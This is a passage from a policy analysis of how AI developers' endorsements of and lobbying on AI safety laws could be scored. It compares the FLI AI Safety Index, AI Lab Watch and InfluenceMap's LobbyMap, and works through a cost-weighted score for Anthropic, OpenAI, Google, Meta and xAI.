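The table of committed and uncommitted developers assumed that an endorsement decides whether a law passes. In practice it usually changes the odds by a few percentage points at most, so the cost of endorsing is much smaller than the cost of the law:

Expected cost of endorsing = added cost of the law × change in the chance that it passes

Suppose an endorsement of the audit law raises its chance of passing from 50% to 55%. The uncommitted developer's expected cost of endorsing falls from $55 million a year to $2.75 million, far below the $30 million the reputation is worth. It would now endorse the law too, and an observer could no longer tell it apart from the committed developer. At this level of influence, endorsing would cost an uncommitted developer more than the reputation is worth only if the law cost it more than $600 million a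 year.

Support costs even less when the outcome is already clear. Raising a bill's chance of passing from 99% to 99.2%, or from 1% to 1.2%, costs the uncommitted developer an expected $110,000 a year. A company can therefore look bold by endorsing a strict bill that legislators have already abandoned.

Expected cost is an incomplete measure, because an endorsement can also bind a company later. Legislators can quote it when they introduce the next bill, and the company would look foolish opposing a provision it had praised a year earlier. A specific endorsement binds a company more than general praise does, because a company that has endorsed "independent audits" can still object to every particular audit rule.

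A developer can also lower its expected costs by weakening a bill before endorsing it. Suppose a bill would cost a developer $55 million a year and has a 40% chance of passing, for an expected cost of $22 million a year. The developer persuades legislators to cut the requirements until they would cost it $10 million a year, and the bill's chance of passing rises to 80%. The developer then endorses the bill, which now has an expected cost of $8 million a year. A scorer who looked only at the endorsement would give the developer credit for accepting a burden, even though its involvement reduced its expected cost by $14 million a year.

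Weakening a bill may benefit the public if it makes the bill more likely to pass. If the original bill would prevent $100 million of harm a year and has a 40% chance of passing, and the weaker one would prevent $60 million and has an 80% chance, the change raises the expected benefit from $40 million to $48 million a year. Defenders of Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 argue similarly that the company was trying to turn a strong bill that couldn't pass into a weaker one that could. Critics reply that strong support from one of the few leading developers would have improved the original bill's chances. Governor Newsom vetoed the amended version, so the amendments weren't enough, but nobody can know whether firmer support would have been.

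A scorer should record the version of the bill the developer first responded to, the version it endorsed, and the changes it asked for. A developer that endorses a bill after getting the audit requirement removed has supported the bill's disclosure rules and opposed audits.

### Trade associations and political spending

A company can endorse a law in its own name while paying others to oppose it. The trade groups that opposed New York's RAISE Act included Tech:NYC, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the AI Alliance, to which Meta belongs. A member company could have said publicly that it disagreed, as Arco's support for the gasoline rules shows. A member's silence is weak evidence that it agreed, or at least didn't mind.

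A developer's membership in a trade association should count against its endorsement of a law only if the association opposed that law. According to *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which lobbies on data centres. Their membership is almost no evidence of their attitude towards safety audits.

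A company that endorses a state AI law while asking Congress to block such laws weakens its endorsement, because it reduces the chance that it will have to comply. In August 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Google supported a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Anthropic opposed it. A scorer should check whether a company that supports preemption would accept an equally strict federal rule in exchange, as OpenAI later suggested it would on audits.

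Counts of lobbyists are harder to interpret. Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, about a quarter of the total, worked on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. Microsoft had 63 and Meta had 55, but Intuit, which makes accounting software, had 51, more than Amazon. Disclosure forms list the subject of the lobbying but need not reveal whether a company supported or opposed a bill, so a large number shows little beyond interest in AI policy.

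Election spending is clearer evidence, because donors choose a side. The largest AI group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with the candidates it supports. It reportedly had more than $100 million when it was announced in August 2025, and two OpenAI executives, Greg Brockman and Chris Lehane, were involved. Meta has set up two super PACs, reportedly with tens of millions of dollars each. All three describe themselves as supporting innovation, which in practice usually means lighter regulation.

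In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that backs AI safeguards. The gift is at least twenty times the likely yearly cost of complying with SB 53. It was also a certain cost, whereas an endorsement costs money only if the law passes. But it was only about half a day's revenue for Anthropic at the time, and it could help elect legislators who favour the rules Anthropic prefers.

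OpenAI states that it does not fund any super PAC. A scorer should accept that unless there is evidence against it, and shouldn't count Leading the Future's money as OpenAI's spending. But Lehane leads OpenAI's policy work and announces its endorsements, so his involvement in Leading the Future, which backs candidates who favour lighter rules, is relevant to how seriously legislators should take the endorsements. It is fairest to record the super PAC next to OpenAI's endorsements and name the individuals involved. Meta's case is simpler because the company itself funded its super PACs, and it mildly praised SB 53 at around the time it was setting them up.

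### Cost is not merit

The most serious objection to weighting endorsements by cost is that an expensive law may be a bad one. A law requiring each developer to employ a thousand inspectors who never test a model would cost at least $100 million a year and prevent no harm. Responsible companies should oppose it, but a simple cost-weighted score would reward companies that endorsed it. Conversely, SB 53's ban on false safety statements costs an honest company almost nothing and may do more good than an expensive audit of vague promises.

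The objection also applies to laws that do some good. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, has harshly criticised AI companies' lobbying, but he thinks neutrality can be reasonable. Writing about Anthropic's position on SB 1047, he argues that a company that believes a bill is only slightly better than nothing may be right to let it fail and aim for one with fewer drawbacks.

Opposing a bill to wait for a better one can be correct even for someone who wants strict regulation. Suppose a bill would do 5 units of good, and its failure would create a 40% chance of a bill worth 30 units the following year. Waiting is then worth 12 units on average, more than the 5 from passing the first bill. But a company that wants no regulation at all can make the same argument every year. The later bill may also require less, as in California, where the bill that followed SB 1047 had fewer drawbacks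 for developers but dropped the duty of reasonable care and the mandatory audits.

Stein-Perlman described a hypothetical company that thought the EU AI Act was almost certain to pass and contained serious defects that burdened the company without improving safety. It might publicly support the act's goals and quietly try to remove the defects, which would technically be lobbying to weaken the act. He didn't claim that any company had done this. He later wrote that he believed OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta had privately lobbied to make the act worse, in a way that contradicted OpenAI's public statements.

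Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is lobbying to remove duties from a bill or to add them, because they don't see the proposed changes. A company can solve this by publishing its amendments, as Anthropic did with its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, which contained requests of both kinds. A scorer should give a private objection less benefit of the doubt than a published one.

A score can answer the main objection by keeping a law's merit separate from its cost to the developer. Before looking at who supported the law, people with no financial stake in it would judge whether each provision is likely to reduce risk enough to justify its cost. If they think a provision isn't worth its cost, developers lose no points for opposing it and gain none for endorsing it, however expensive it is. If they think it is, a developer's support is stronger evidence of commitment when the provision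 would cost that developer more. Support for a cheap but useful law is recorded as helpful but counts little as evidence of commitment.

The judges will sometimes disagree, most obviously over SB 1047. Whether they see Anthropic's neutrality on the bill as a failure will depend on whether they think its audits would have worked or been a formality. Averaging the two views would hide why the judges disagree, so a scorer should publish a score for each. Neutrality deserves the most respect if the company named the bill's defects, proposed replacement text, and then supported a later bill that fixed those defects without removing the protections around them.

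## How the FLI AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch treat advocacy

Two public scorecards have recorded how AI developers respond to legislation. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gives legislative positions a small weight in its AI Safety Index grades. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch alone, listed them on a separate page and gave them no points. Neither scorecard weights a developer's position by what the law would cost it.

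### From evidence to grades

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. FLI's staff chose 37 indicators in six domains and collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports and outside benchmarks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai also answered FLI's survey, but xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition.

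The staff then put the evidence for each domain into a grading sheet, with a definition of each indicator, the reason it matters and a short entry on each company. Seven reviewers from universities and non-profits read the sheets. Each reviewer gave a company one letter grade for a whole domain rather than grading each indicator, and not every reviewer graded every domain.

FLI counts an A as 4.0, a B as 3.0, a C as 2.0, a D as 1.0 and an F as 0, and adds or subtracts about 0.3 for a plus or minus. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score. If three reviewers gave a company a B, a C+ and a C in one domain, its score there would be 2.43. If its other five domains averaged 2.0, its overall score would be 2.07, a C.

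| Developer | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | B− |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D+ |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D |

The winter scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03, but that took it below the 2.3 needed for a C+. One passage in the summer report still gives OpenAI a C+, but the main table and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) give a C, which matches its score.

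### How far advocacy can move a grade

The FLI index covers legislative positions under an indicator called "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations", one of ten in the domain on information sharing and public messaging. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, policy engagement would count for a tenth of one of the six domains, or 1/60 of the overall score. Moving a company from an F to an A on it would add about 0.07 points to that score, less than a fifth of the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

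The Future of Life Institute lets reviewers decide which indicators matter most. But even if every reviewer gave policy engagement half the weight in its domain, raising a company's grade on it from an F to an A would add 0.33 points to its overall score, still not enough for OpenAI to catch Anthropic. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell what weights the reviewers used.

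An indicator with little weight can still change a company's letter grade. In summer 2026, OpenAI was 0.02 points short of a C+. With equal weights, it could have reached a C+ by raising its policy engagement grade from a C to a B+. Its rank would have stayed the same, but most news coverage reports the letter grade.

The grades suggest that advocacy counted for little. Google and Meta have very similar legislative records in the Index. Both lobbied to limit the EU AI Act, opposed SB 1047, wanted federal rules to replace state ones, and belong to a trade association that opposed the Illinois audit law, SB 315. Yet Google DeepMind got a B− for the domain and Meta got a D+, a difference of 1.4 grade points. Other indicators probably explain most of the gap. Google submitted a report to the G7's voluntary disclosure scheme and signed the EU Code of Practice, and Meta did neither. xAI got a D,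 although the sheet records it opposing no laws and supporting one, SB 1047, in a post by Elon Musk.

Two of the ten indicators concern FLI's own projects. One is whether a company answered FLI's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. With equal weights, the two together count twice as much as a company's entire record on legislation.

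The superintelligence statement is a kind of advocacy, and the ban it calls for would cost frontier developers far more than any bill discussed so far. No leader of the five developers signed it. FLI also reports that six employees signed at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI. They signed for themselves, so their signatures don't show what the companies support.

### What the grading scale rewards

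The sheet describes each grade for reviewers. A company earns an A if, among other things, it "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards". A B requires support for "most safety initiatives while maintaining some self-interest". A company with mixed or neutral positions fits a C, one that discourages stronger oversight fits a D, and one that actively undermines safety regulation fits an F.

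None of these descriptions refers to what a law requires or what the company already does. Suppose legislators propose three disclosure laws and one audit law. Company P endorses the three disclosure laws, which add $1.5 million a year to its costs, and ignores the audit law. Company Q endorses only the audit law, which would cost it $55 million a year. Company P supports most safety initiatives and would probably get a B. Company Q's record looks mixed, and it could easily get a C despite accepting more than thirty times the cost.

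The phrase "some self-interest" comes closest to a test of cost. A reviewer could use it to mark down a company that supports a law for its own gain. But the scale includes no guidance on how to recognise self-interest or how much it should matter, so reviewers could judge the same endorsement quite differently.

The scale also combines a company's disclosures, its cooperation with outside evaluators, and its advocacy into one grade. A company that publishes excellent safety documents but lobbies against every bill matches none of the five descriptions. The reviewer has to balance the two, and readers see only the final grade.

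Some of the other sheets give more guidance. For the indicator on how companies treat whistleblowers, the Future of Life Institute describes best practice and asks reviewers to weight evidence from the past 24 months twice as heavily as older evidence. The policy sheet has no such notes. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but endorsed SB 315 in 2026, so its record looks better to a reviewer who gives more weight to recent evidence.

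The summer 2026 sheets contain some of the information needed for a cost estimate. FLI added relevant provisions of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 to show reviewers the obligations that companies already face. The sheet on incident reporting, for example, sets out the legal deadlines alongside each company's own practice. The policy entries have nothing similar. They would be much more informative if FLI added to each endorsement whether the company already did what the law requires and whether the law's passage was still in doubt.

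### From "lobbying" to "policy engagement"

In July 2025 the indicator was called "Lobbying on AI safety regulations" and covered the EU AI Act, state laws and federal preemption. The Future of Life Institute gave fairly detailed entries for the seven companies it covered, though it found no public information on DeepSeek or Zhipu (now Z.ai). For Google's position on the EU act, it recorded the argument that rules should apply to businesses that build products on general-purpose models instead of to the models themselves.

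By December 2025 the indicator had its broader name, and the Future of Life Institute had started counting work on technical standards. This gave some Chinese companies an entry for the first time. DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary national standard on security for generative AI, though the standard doesn't mention frontier risks. Alibaba helped draft a binding standard on labelling AI-generated content. The December sheet also added companies' positions on SB 53.

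The summer 2026 sheet added positions on SB 315 and, for some companies, political spending. It records Anthropic's gift to Public First Action. OpenAI's entry lists the super PAC Leading the Future, which had raised more than $125 million and spent almost $16 million by May 2026, and includes Lehane's statement that OpenAI does not directly fund any super PAC. FLI leaves out Meta's two super PACs, so a reviewer relying on the sheet would think OpenAI had closer links to election spending than Meta.

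FLI also shortened older entries in each edition, which caused at least one error. The July 2025 sheet recorded Musk's support under the heading of SB 1047. Later editions dropped the heading, so xAI's entry now records that Musk "publicly supported the bill" but does not identify which bill.

### Rhetoric and conduct

A main finding of the summer 2026 edition is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". The Future of Life Institute reports that reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differ from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The reviewers contrasted the warnings of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with a parent company that was "largely uncooperative on policy". They found xAI mostly silent on policy apart from Musk's support for SB 1047. The report recommends that OpenAI and Google DeepMind align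 their policy positions with their stated safety commitments.

The comparison is useful because it treats a company's positions on legislation as conduct and tests its words against them. But Google could appear to close the gap between Hassabis's warnings and its own lobbying by endorsing a disclosure law that costs little to comply with.

The reviewers were harshest about OpenAI's changes of position. They criticised it for opposing SB 53, for "backtracking on Illinois legislation within a month" and for its connection to Leading the Future. The Illinois comment probably refers to OpenAI's support for SB 3444, the liability shield, shortly before it endorsed SB 315. The policy sheet omits SB 3444, so reviewers who relied on it would have missed OpenAI's support and Anthropic's opposition. The omission is serious for anyone weighing cost, because endorsing SB 3444 had a negative cost.

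The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect OpenAI's endorsement of four California bills in September, its support for the FRONTIER Act's audits, or Anthropic's draft federal bill.

### AI Lab Watch's scorecard

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024, describing it as unfunded and unaffiliated with any organisation, and rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in 2025. He listed actions that companies could take to prevent extreme risks, graded seven companies on each and combined the results into a percentage. The version of AI Lab Watch dated 13 July 2025 had these weights:

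| Category | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | Testing models for dangerous capabilities |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | Preparing for models that fake good behaviour and evade controls |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | Publishing research and helping outside researchers |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | Stopping users from causing catastrophes with a model |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | Protecting model weights and code from the most capable attackers |
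| Sharing risk information | 8% | Reporting incidents, risks and capabilities |
| Planning | 6% | Preparing for dangerous capabilities to arrive soon |

AI Lab Watch's category weights add up to 100%, and none of the categories covers advocacy. Anthropic scored 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5% and xAI 3%. Unlike the Index, AI Lab Watch had few enough categories that adding one could change the ranking. If Stein-Perlman had added an advocacy category worth 10% and reduced the others in proportion, OpenAI would have needed to score about 36 percentage points higher than Google DeepMind on advocacy to overtake it.

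Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that "I endorse the words more than the numbers" and that the weights were largely judgement calls. When he announced the rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader asked what a score of 100% or 37% meant. He defended the numbers as much better than any existing substitute. The question is reasonable, and a score in dollars answers it better, because an added cost of $10 million a year has a concrete meaning even if the estimate is rough.

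Stein-Perlman kept legislative positions on a separate page, which he called "new-ish" in *AI Lab Watch*'s newsletter of 10 July 2024. The page linked to letters, news reports and other sources. It had no scores, which avoided false precision but left readers to decide how much each position mattered.

Scores commonly leave out advocacy. SaferAI, a research non-profit, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. Its ratings can indicate whether a company has promised much, but a company with an excellent framework would lose no points for lobbying against every law that would enforce it.

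### The case for awarding points

Soon after the 2024 launch, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, urged Stein-Perlman to award points for how companies act on legislation. His organisation had co-sponsored SB 1047, and he had found some companies much more hostile to it than others. He thought companies' conduct on legislation probably separated good companies from bad ones better than the existing criteria did. Stein-Perlman replied that if someone wrote a good account of the companies' policy advocacy, he would link to it and perhaps defer to it. He later built his own page on the subject, but the 2025 scorecard still gave no points for advocacy.

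Hendrycks's argument is strong because a company's lobbying can affect the rules for every developer, while its safety tests affect only its own models. Lobbying is also harder to fake than a safety page on a website, because legislators and sponsors see who turns up to oppose a bill. But much of this evidence is private. Another reader asked Hendrycks which companies had been most hostile, since a scorer can't use the observation without names and details. Stein-Perlman himself thought that companies opposed regulation more in private than in public, in which case a score based on public positions would be too high for all of them, especially the most discreet.

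In the same comment, Hendrycks objected that the scorecard gave too many points for voluntary commitments, which companies can easily break. Endorsements of laws that would cost a company little have a similar weakness, but they would still earn points in an advocacy category that isn't weighted by cost.

After the California legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, Stein-Perlman judged that strong regulation was not under consideration and that every US frontier company opposed it to varying degrees. He thought even Anthropic basically opposed rules that went beyond transparency, although its other advocacy was better than its competitors'. He also noted that companies tended to support policies that put no duties on them, such as AI infrastructure and government use of AI.

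His judgement fits the evidence up to 2025 reasonably well, since Anthropic was neutral on SB 1047 and endorsed a much weaker law. It needs revising for 2026 because Anthropic has since endorsed mandatory audits and proposed a law that would let a judge halt a dangerous model, and OpenAI has backed federal audits. A sceptic could still argue that both companies prefer laws that cost them less than the strictest bills available.

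### Different records of the same positions

The two scorecards sometimes describe the same company's position in different ways.

| Position | Index policy sheet | Stein-Perlman |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on SB 1047 | Early concerns, then "cautious support" from its chief executive | Neutral on the final version |
| OpenAI on SB 53 | "No public stance" | Opposed |
| Meta on SB 53 | "No public stance" | Mild praise after the bill had passed |
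| Anthropic on the RAISE Act | No position recorded | Criticism from its head of policy |

The disagreement about Anthropic's position on SB 1047 comes from Amodei's hedged letter to the governor. FLI emphasised the favourable half, while Stein-Perlman thought that many people had read the letter as more supportive than it was. "Neutral" is the more accurate label, because Anthropic did not ask the governor to sign the bill. The choice hardly affects the Index score, since the difference between a B and a C on one equally weighted indicator is less than 0.02 points. It would matter a great deal in a cost-weighted score, because the bill's requirements were so demanding.

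FLI's staff and reviewers contradict each other on OpenAI and SB 53. The policy sheet lists OpenAI as having "no public stance" on the bill, while the section on preemption describes OpenAI's letter asking California to align its rules with federal and global ones. The reviewers then criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53. "Opposed" is more accurate than "no public stance", but neither is exact, since the letter asked for an exemption. A scorer should quote what a company asked for in its letter, because a label such as "opposed" or "supported" omits the details that determine the cost.

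The sheet also misdescribes SB 1047. It reports Meta's complaint about the bill's "pre-deployment risk assessments and licensing", although the bill that passed had no licensing rule. A reader who took this at face value would think Meta had resisted a far more expensive law. For OpenAI, the sheet lists objections to third-party evaluations and incident reporting, but OpenAI's letter to the bill's author did not mention audits. OpenAI may have raised these objections elsewhere, but a scorer should check the original letters before relying on either entry.

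These errors don't consistently favour one company. The Index is lenient to Anthropic on SB 1047 and the RAISE Act and to OpenAI on SB 53, and it omits both Meta's favourable comment and its super PACs. The errors look more like the result of summarising many sources in a few lines than of bias.

### Who does the grading

FLI campaigns on the subject it grades. The superintelligence statement is FLI's own, and Axios reported that FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, warned when the July results came out that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff". The Index argues that self-governance is no longer enough and calls for external verification and a minimum standard for every company. A developer that sincerely believed a bill would do harm could fairly complain that the Index marks it down for disagreeing with FLI.

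Some of the reviewers have also advocated for the laws in question. Sneha Revanur founded and runs Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that worked on SB 53. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed the professors' letter supporting SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute states that it chose reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". The second claim is easiest to defend if it refers to financial ties to the companies. Someone who campaigned for a bill knows a lot about who helped and who obstructed it, but may also feel grateful to the companies that endorsed it.

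Campaigners also value an endorsement because it helps a bill pass, whatever it costs the company. The Index's grading scale suits them better than it suits someone judging a company's commitment, though FLI may not have designed it with campaigners in mind.

FLI has several safeguards. Its staff collect the evidence and the reviewers set the grades. SaferAI supplied evidence for the frameworks domain, but the reviewers did all the scoring there too. They grade each company against absolute standards, not against the other companies. FLI also publishes the companies' survey answers and the full sheets, so anyone can check an entry against its sources.

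Averaging also limits any one reviewer's influence. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade by a full letter out of gratitude, the domain score would rise by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04. That could change a letter grade but would rarely change a rank. To limit this effect, FLI could ask reviewers who had worked on a bill to ignore it when grading, and could publish a separate grade for policy engagement so that readers could see how much of a company's result came from its legislative positions.

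AI Lab Watch had no panel to average out the opinions of its author, Stein-Perlman. He wrote openly that he feared an existential catastrophe from AI, and he called OpenAI's letter on SB 53 wrong or deceitful. His main safeguard was that readers could challenge him. In 2024, after a reader suggested letting people change the weights, he made a spreadsheet that allowed it. Anyone who agreed with Hendrycks could have used it to add a row for advocacy.

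AI Lab Watch also gave readers a second record to compare with FLI's until September 2025, when Stein-Perlman announced that he was no longer maintaining the site and might hand it to someone else. FLI still uses an updated version of the site's list of safety research. The site's advocacy page has no entries for the 2026 bills, so readers can't use it to check the Index's coverage of SB 315 and SB 3444.

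## A worked score for five developers

Climate policy already has a method for grading companies' lobbying one position at a time. Since 2015, the non-profit think tank InfluenceMap has run the LobbyMap database, which covered about 600 companies and 300 industry associations by September 2024.

### How LobbyMap scores a company

Under InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology*, analysts score each piece of public evidence, such as comments to regulators, chief executives' statements and company websites, from −2 (opposing) to +2 (strongly supporting). They compare each item with either a specific government proposal or the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. In an older guide, InfluenceMap's *Scoring*, a lawsuit against subsidies for renewable energy scores −2, support for emissions trading with major exceptions scores −1,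 and a letter urging a policymaker to adopt emissions standards scores +2.

The scores go into a grid of 13 climate topics and seven kinds of source. Recent and important items count for more within each cell, and anything more than five years old drops out. The cells combine into a score from 0 to 100, with the most weight on comments to regulators and statements by senior managers. A score above 75 means broad support for climate policy in line with the science, and a score below 50 means growing opposition to it.

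Analysts score trade associations in the same way. Each company also gets a Relationship Score, which is the average of its associations' scores, weighted by analysts' ratings of how strong each membership is and how influential each association is. Membership strength is rated from 1 to 10. In the older guide's example, a seat on an association's executive committee rates 8 and ordinary membership rates 3. If a company has a strong tie (8) to an influential association (9) that scores 20%, and a weak tie (3) to a less influential one (5) that scores 80%, its Relationship Score would be about 30%. A company that publicly disagrees with its association gets a lower strength rating, so the association counts for less.

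LobbyMap measures how active a company is separately from which side it takes. The activity measure, Engagement Intensity, also runs from 0 to 100. A score above 25 means highly active, whether the company lobbies for or against climate policy. InfluenceMap gives no direction score to a company with an intensity below 5, because there is too little evidence to judge.

AI policy has no equivalent of the IPCC, so an AI version of LobbyMap needs another way to decide which laws deserve support. The scores below assume that independent judges found that five of the six laws were worth having and that the sixth, the Illinois liability shield SB 3444, would reduce safety.

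### Whether the scores are reliable

InfluenceMap designed the system to give identical results whoever does the scoring, but it does not seem to have published a test of how often two analysts agree. The nearest evidence comes from attempts to automate scoring. *Automated Evidence Extraction and Scoring for Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (Kolli, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on passages that InfluenceMap's analysts had selected. The model matched the analysts' exact score 34.5% of the time, and was on the same side and within one point 67.3% of the time.

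An earlier benchmark, Morio and Manning's *An NLP Benchmark Dataset for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*, trained models on LobbyMap's labels. The best model reached 57.3% on a standard accuracy measure for identifying a company's stance. It often chose "supporting" where the analyst had chosen "no position or mixed position". These results can't show whether the models were weak or the analysts inconsistent, but they suggest that the boundary between mild support and neutrality is hard to draw. This matters for AI because several of the developers' positions fall close to that boundary.

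A better test compares LobbyMap with a measure built from different data. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2024) uses the lobbying reports that American companies must file. The reports don't have to state which side a company is on, so the paper infers it from whether the company's executives or lobbyists gave mostly to Republicans or Democrats. The resulting measure agreed with LobbyMap's on which side companies took. The same method would work badly for AI safety laws such as the FRONTIER Act and SB 315, which drew support from both parties.

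*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) sets a useful standard for scoring AI companies. Two members of its team separately scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. They settled the other 138 by discussion and then gave each company a week to respond. Judging whether a company has disclosed something is probably easier than judging how strongly it supports a bill, so scorers would probably agree less often on advocacy.

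### Ratings for six laws

The ratings in this section are illustrative judgements that no second scorer has checked. A law's cost rating is −1 if it saves a developer money, 0 if it has no measurable cost, 1 if it probably costs less than $1 million a year, and 2 if it costs $1 million to $10 million a year. The rating is 3 if the law costs more than $10 million a year or could cause a single loss above $100 million.

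| Law | Cost rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 3 | Uncapped damages after a catastrophe, plus yearly audits |
| SB 53 | 1 | Mostly requires documents that developers already publish |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | 2 | Outside audits and fines of up to $30 million |
| SB 315 | 2 | A yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| SB 3444 | −1 | Protects developers from negligence claims after a disaster |
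| FRONTIER Act | 3 | Twice-yearly assessments, and orders that can halt a model |

The RAISE Act's rating is based on the 2025 text because companies were reacting to that version. Each law has one rating for all five companies. This is a simplification, because SB 53 required more new work from xAI than from Anthropic, and SB 1047 would have burdened Meta most.

The position scale follows LobbyMap's. A company gets +2 for endorsing a whole bill and +1 for general praise, hedged support or support for part of it. It gets 0 for neutrality, −1 for objections or support that depends on weakening the bill, and −2 for outright opposition.

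Most of the ratings follow directly from positions described in earlier sections, but a few need explaining:

- Anthropic gets 0 on SB 1047 because its letter to the governor stopped short of asking him to sign, and −1 on the RAISE Act because its head of policy criticised the 2025 text.
- OpenAI gets −1 on SB 53 for requesting an exemption, and +1 on the FRONTIER Act because it backed only parts of it.
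- Google gets −2 on SB 1047 for registering "oppose unless amended", and Meta gets −1 for registering "concerns".
- Meta gets +1 on SB 53 because its mild praise came before the governor signed the bill.
- xAI gets +1 on SB 1047 for Elon Musk's hedged post. Counting a chief executive's post as the company's position follows LobbyMap, which gives managers' statements some of its highest weights.

A dash in the table means no known position. The Future of Life Institute lists xAI as having no public stance on SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, and for Google it lists only trade groups' positions on those bills. Its sheet does not cover SB 3444 or the FRONTIER Act, so the dashes for those two are less certain, and statements by Google, Meta or xAI could fill them.

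### Three ways to add up the positions

Each cell shows the company's position multiplied by the law's cost rating.

| Law | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 0 × 3 = 0 | −2 × 3 = −6 | −2 × 3 = −6 | −1 × 3 = −3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| SB 53 | 2 × 1 = 2 | −1 × 1 = −1 | – | 1 × 1 = 1 | – |
| RAISE Act | −1 × 2 = −2 | – | – | – | – |
| SB 315 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | – | – | – |
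| SB 3444 | −2 × −1 = 2 | 2 × −1 = −2 | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act | – | 1 × 3 = 3 | – | – | – |
| **Total, every law equal** | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total, weighted by cost** | 6 | −2 | −6 | −2 | 3 |
| Trade association deduction | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| **Total after deduction** | 6 | −2 | −8.5 | −4.5 | 3 |

The first total adds up the positions and ignores the cost ratings. The second adds up the products in the cells.

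The third subtracts half a point, multiplied by the law's cost rating, whenever a company's trade association opposed a law that the company did not. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which Google and Meta belong, opposed the RAISE Act and SB 315 and registered "oppose unless amended" on SB 53. Google and Meta therefore each lose 0.5 × (2 + 2 + 1) = 2.5 points. Google also has a link to TechNet, which argued that SB 53's disclosure rules could expose trade secrets, but a second association opposing the same law does not increase the deduction. The Future of Life Institute does not link Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI to any group that opposed these laws, though full membership lists might show such links.

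The penalty is only half a point because a member's silence is weak evidence that it agrees with its association. Leippold and colleagues estimated that companies spent about 13% as much against climate policy through trade associations as they did directly, which also suggests that an association's position should count for much less than a company's own. Deducting a full point would lower Meta to −7 and Google to −11 without changing the ranking.

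Under all three methods, Google comes last and Anthropic and xAI finish ahead of Meta. OpenAI leads when every law counts equally but falls behind Anthropic and xAI once laws are weighted by cost. It ties with Meta on the cost-weighted total and moves ahead of Meta after the deduction.

OpenAI's lead under equal counting depends on SB 3444, whose official title is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act. Someone counting endorsements by title would give OpenAI two points for supporting it and take two from Anthropic for opposing it. Without SB 3444, the equal-count totals would be 3 for Anthropic, 1 for xAI, 0 for OpenAI and Meta, and −2 for Google. So most of the difference between the first two methods comes from recognising that this bill reduced developers' obligations, and less comes from the distinctions between cost ratings of 1, 2 and 3.

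### Silence

A simple total counts silence as zero. InfluenceMap's *Comments and Questions* explains that LobbyMap leaves out the empty cell and spreads its weight over the others, so that a company's score doesn't suffer because it ignored policies that don't affect it.

Applying that rule here means dividing each company's cost-weighted total by the sum of the absolute values of the cost ratings for the laws on which it took a position. Anthropic took positions on five laws, rated 3, 1, 2, 2 and −1, so its total of 6 is divided by 9, for an average of 0.67. OpenAI's average is −0.2, Meta's is −0.5 and Google's is −2. xAI's is 3 ÷ 3, or 1, the highest of the five, but it is based on one post by Musk.

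LobbyMap avoids results like this by not scoring companies that are barely active. If we required positions on at least three of the six laws, only Anthropic and OpenAI would get a score, since each took five. Meta took two, and Google and xAI took one each. The number of positions should appear beside every total, because xAI's 3 is based on one position and Anthropic's 6 is based on five.

A developer that stays silent on a low-cost, well-publicised law misses the credit it could have earned by endorsing it. Its total already reflects that, so its silence need not also count as opposition.

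### Reversals over time

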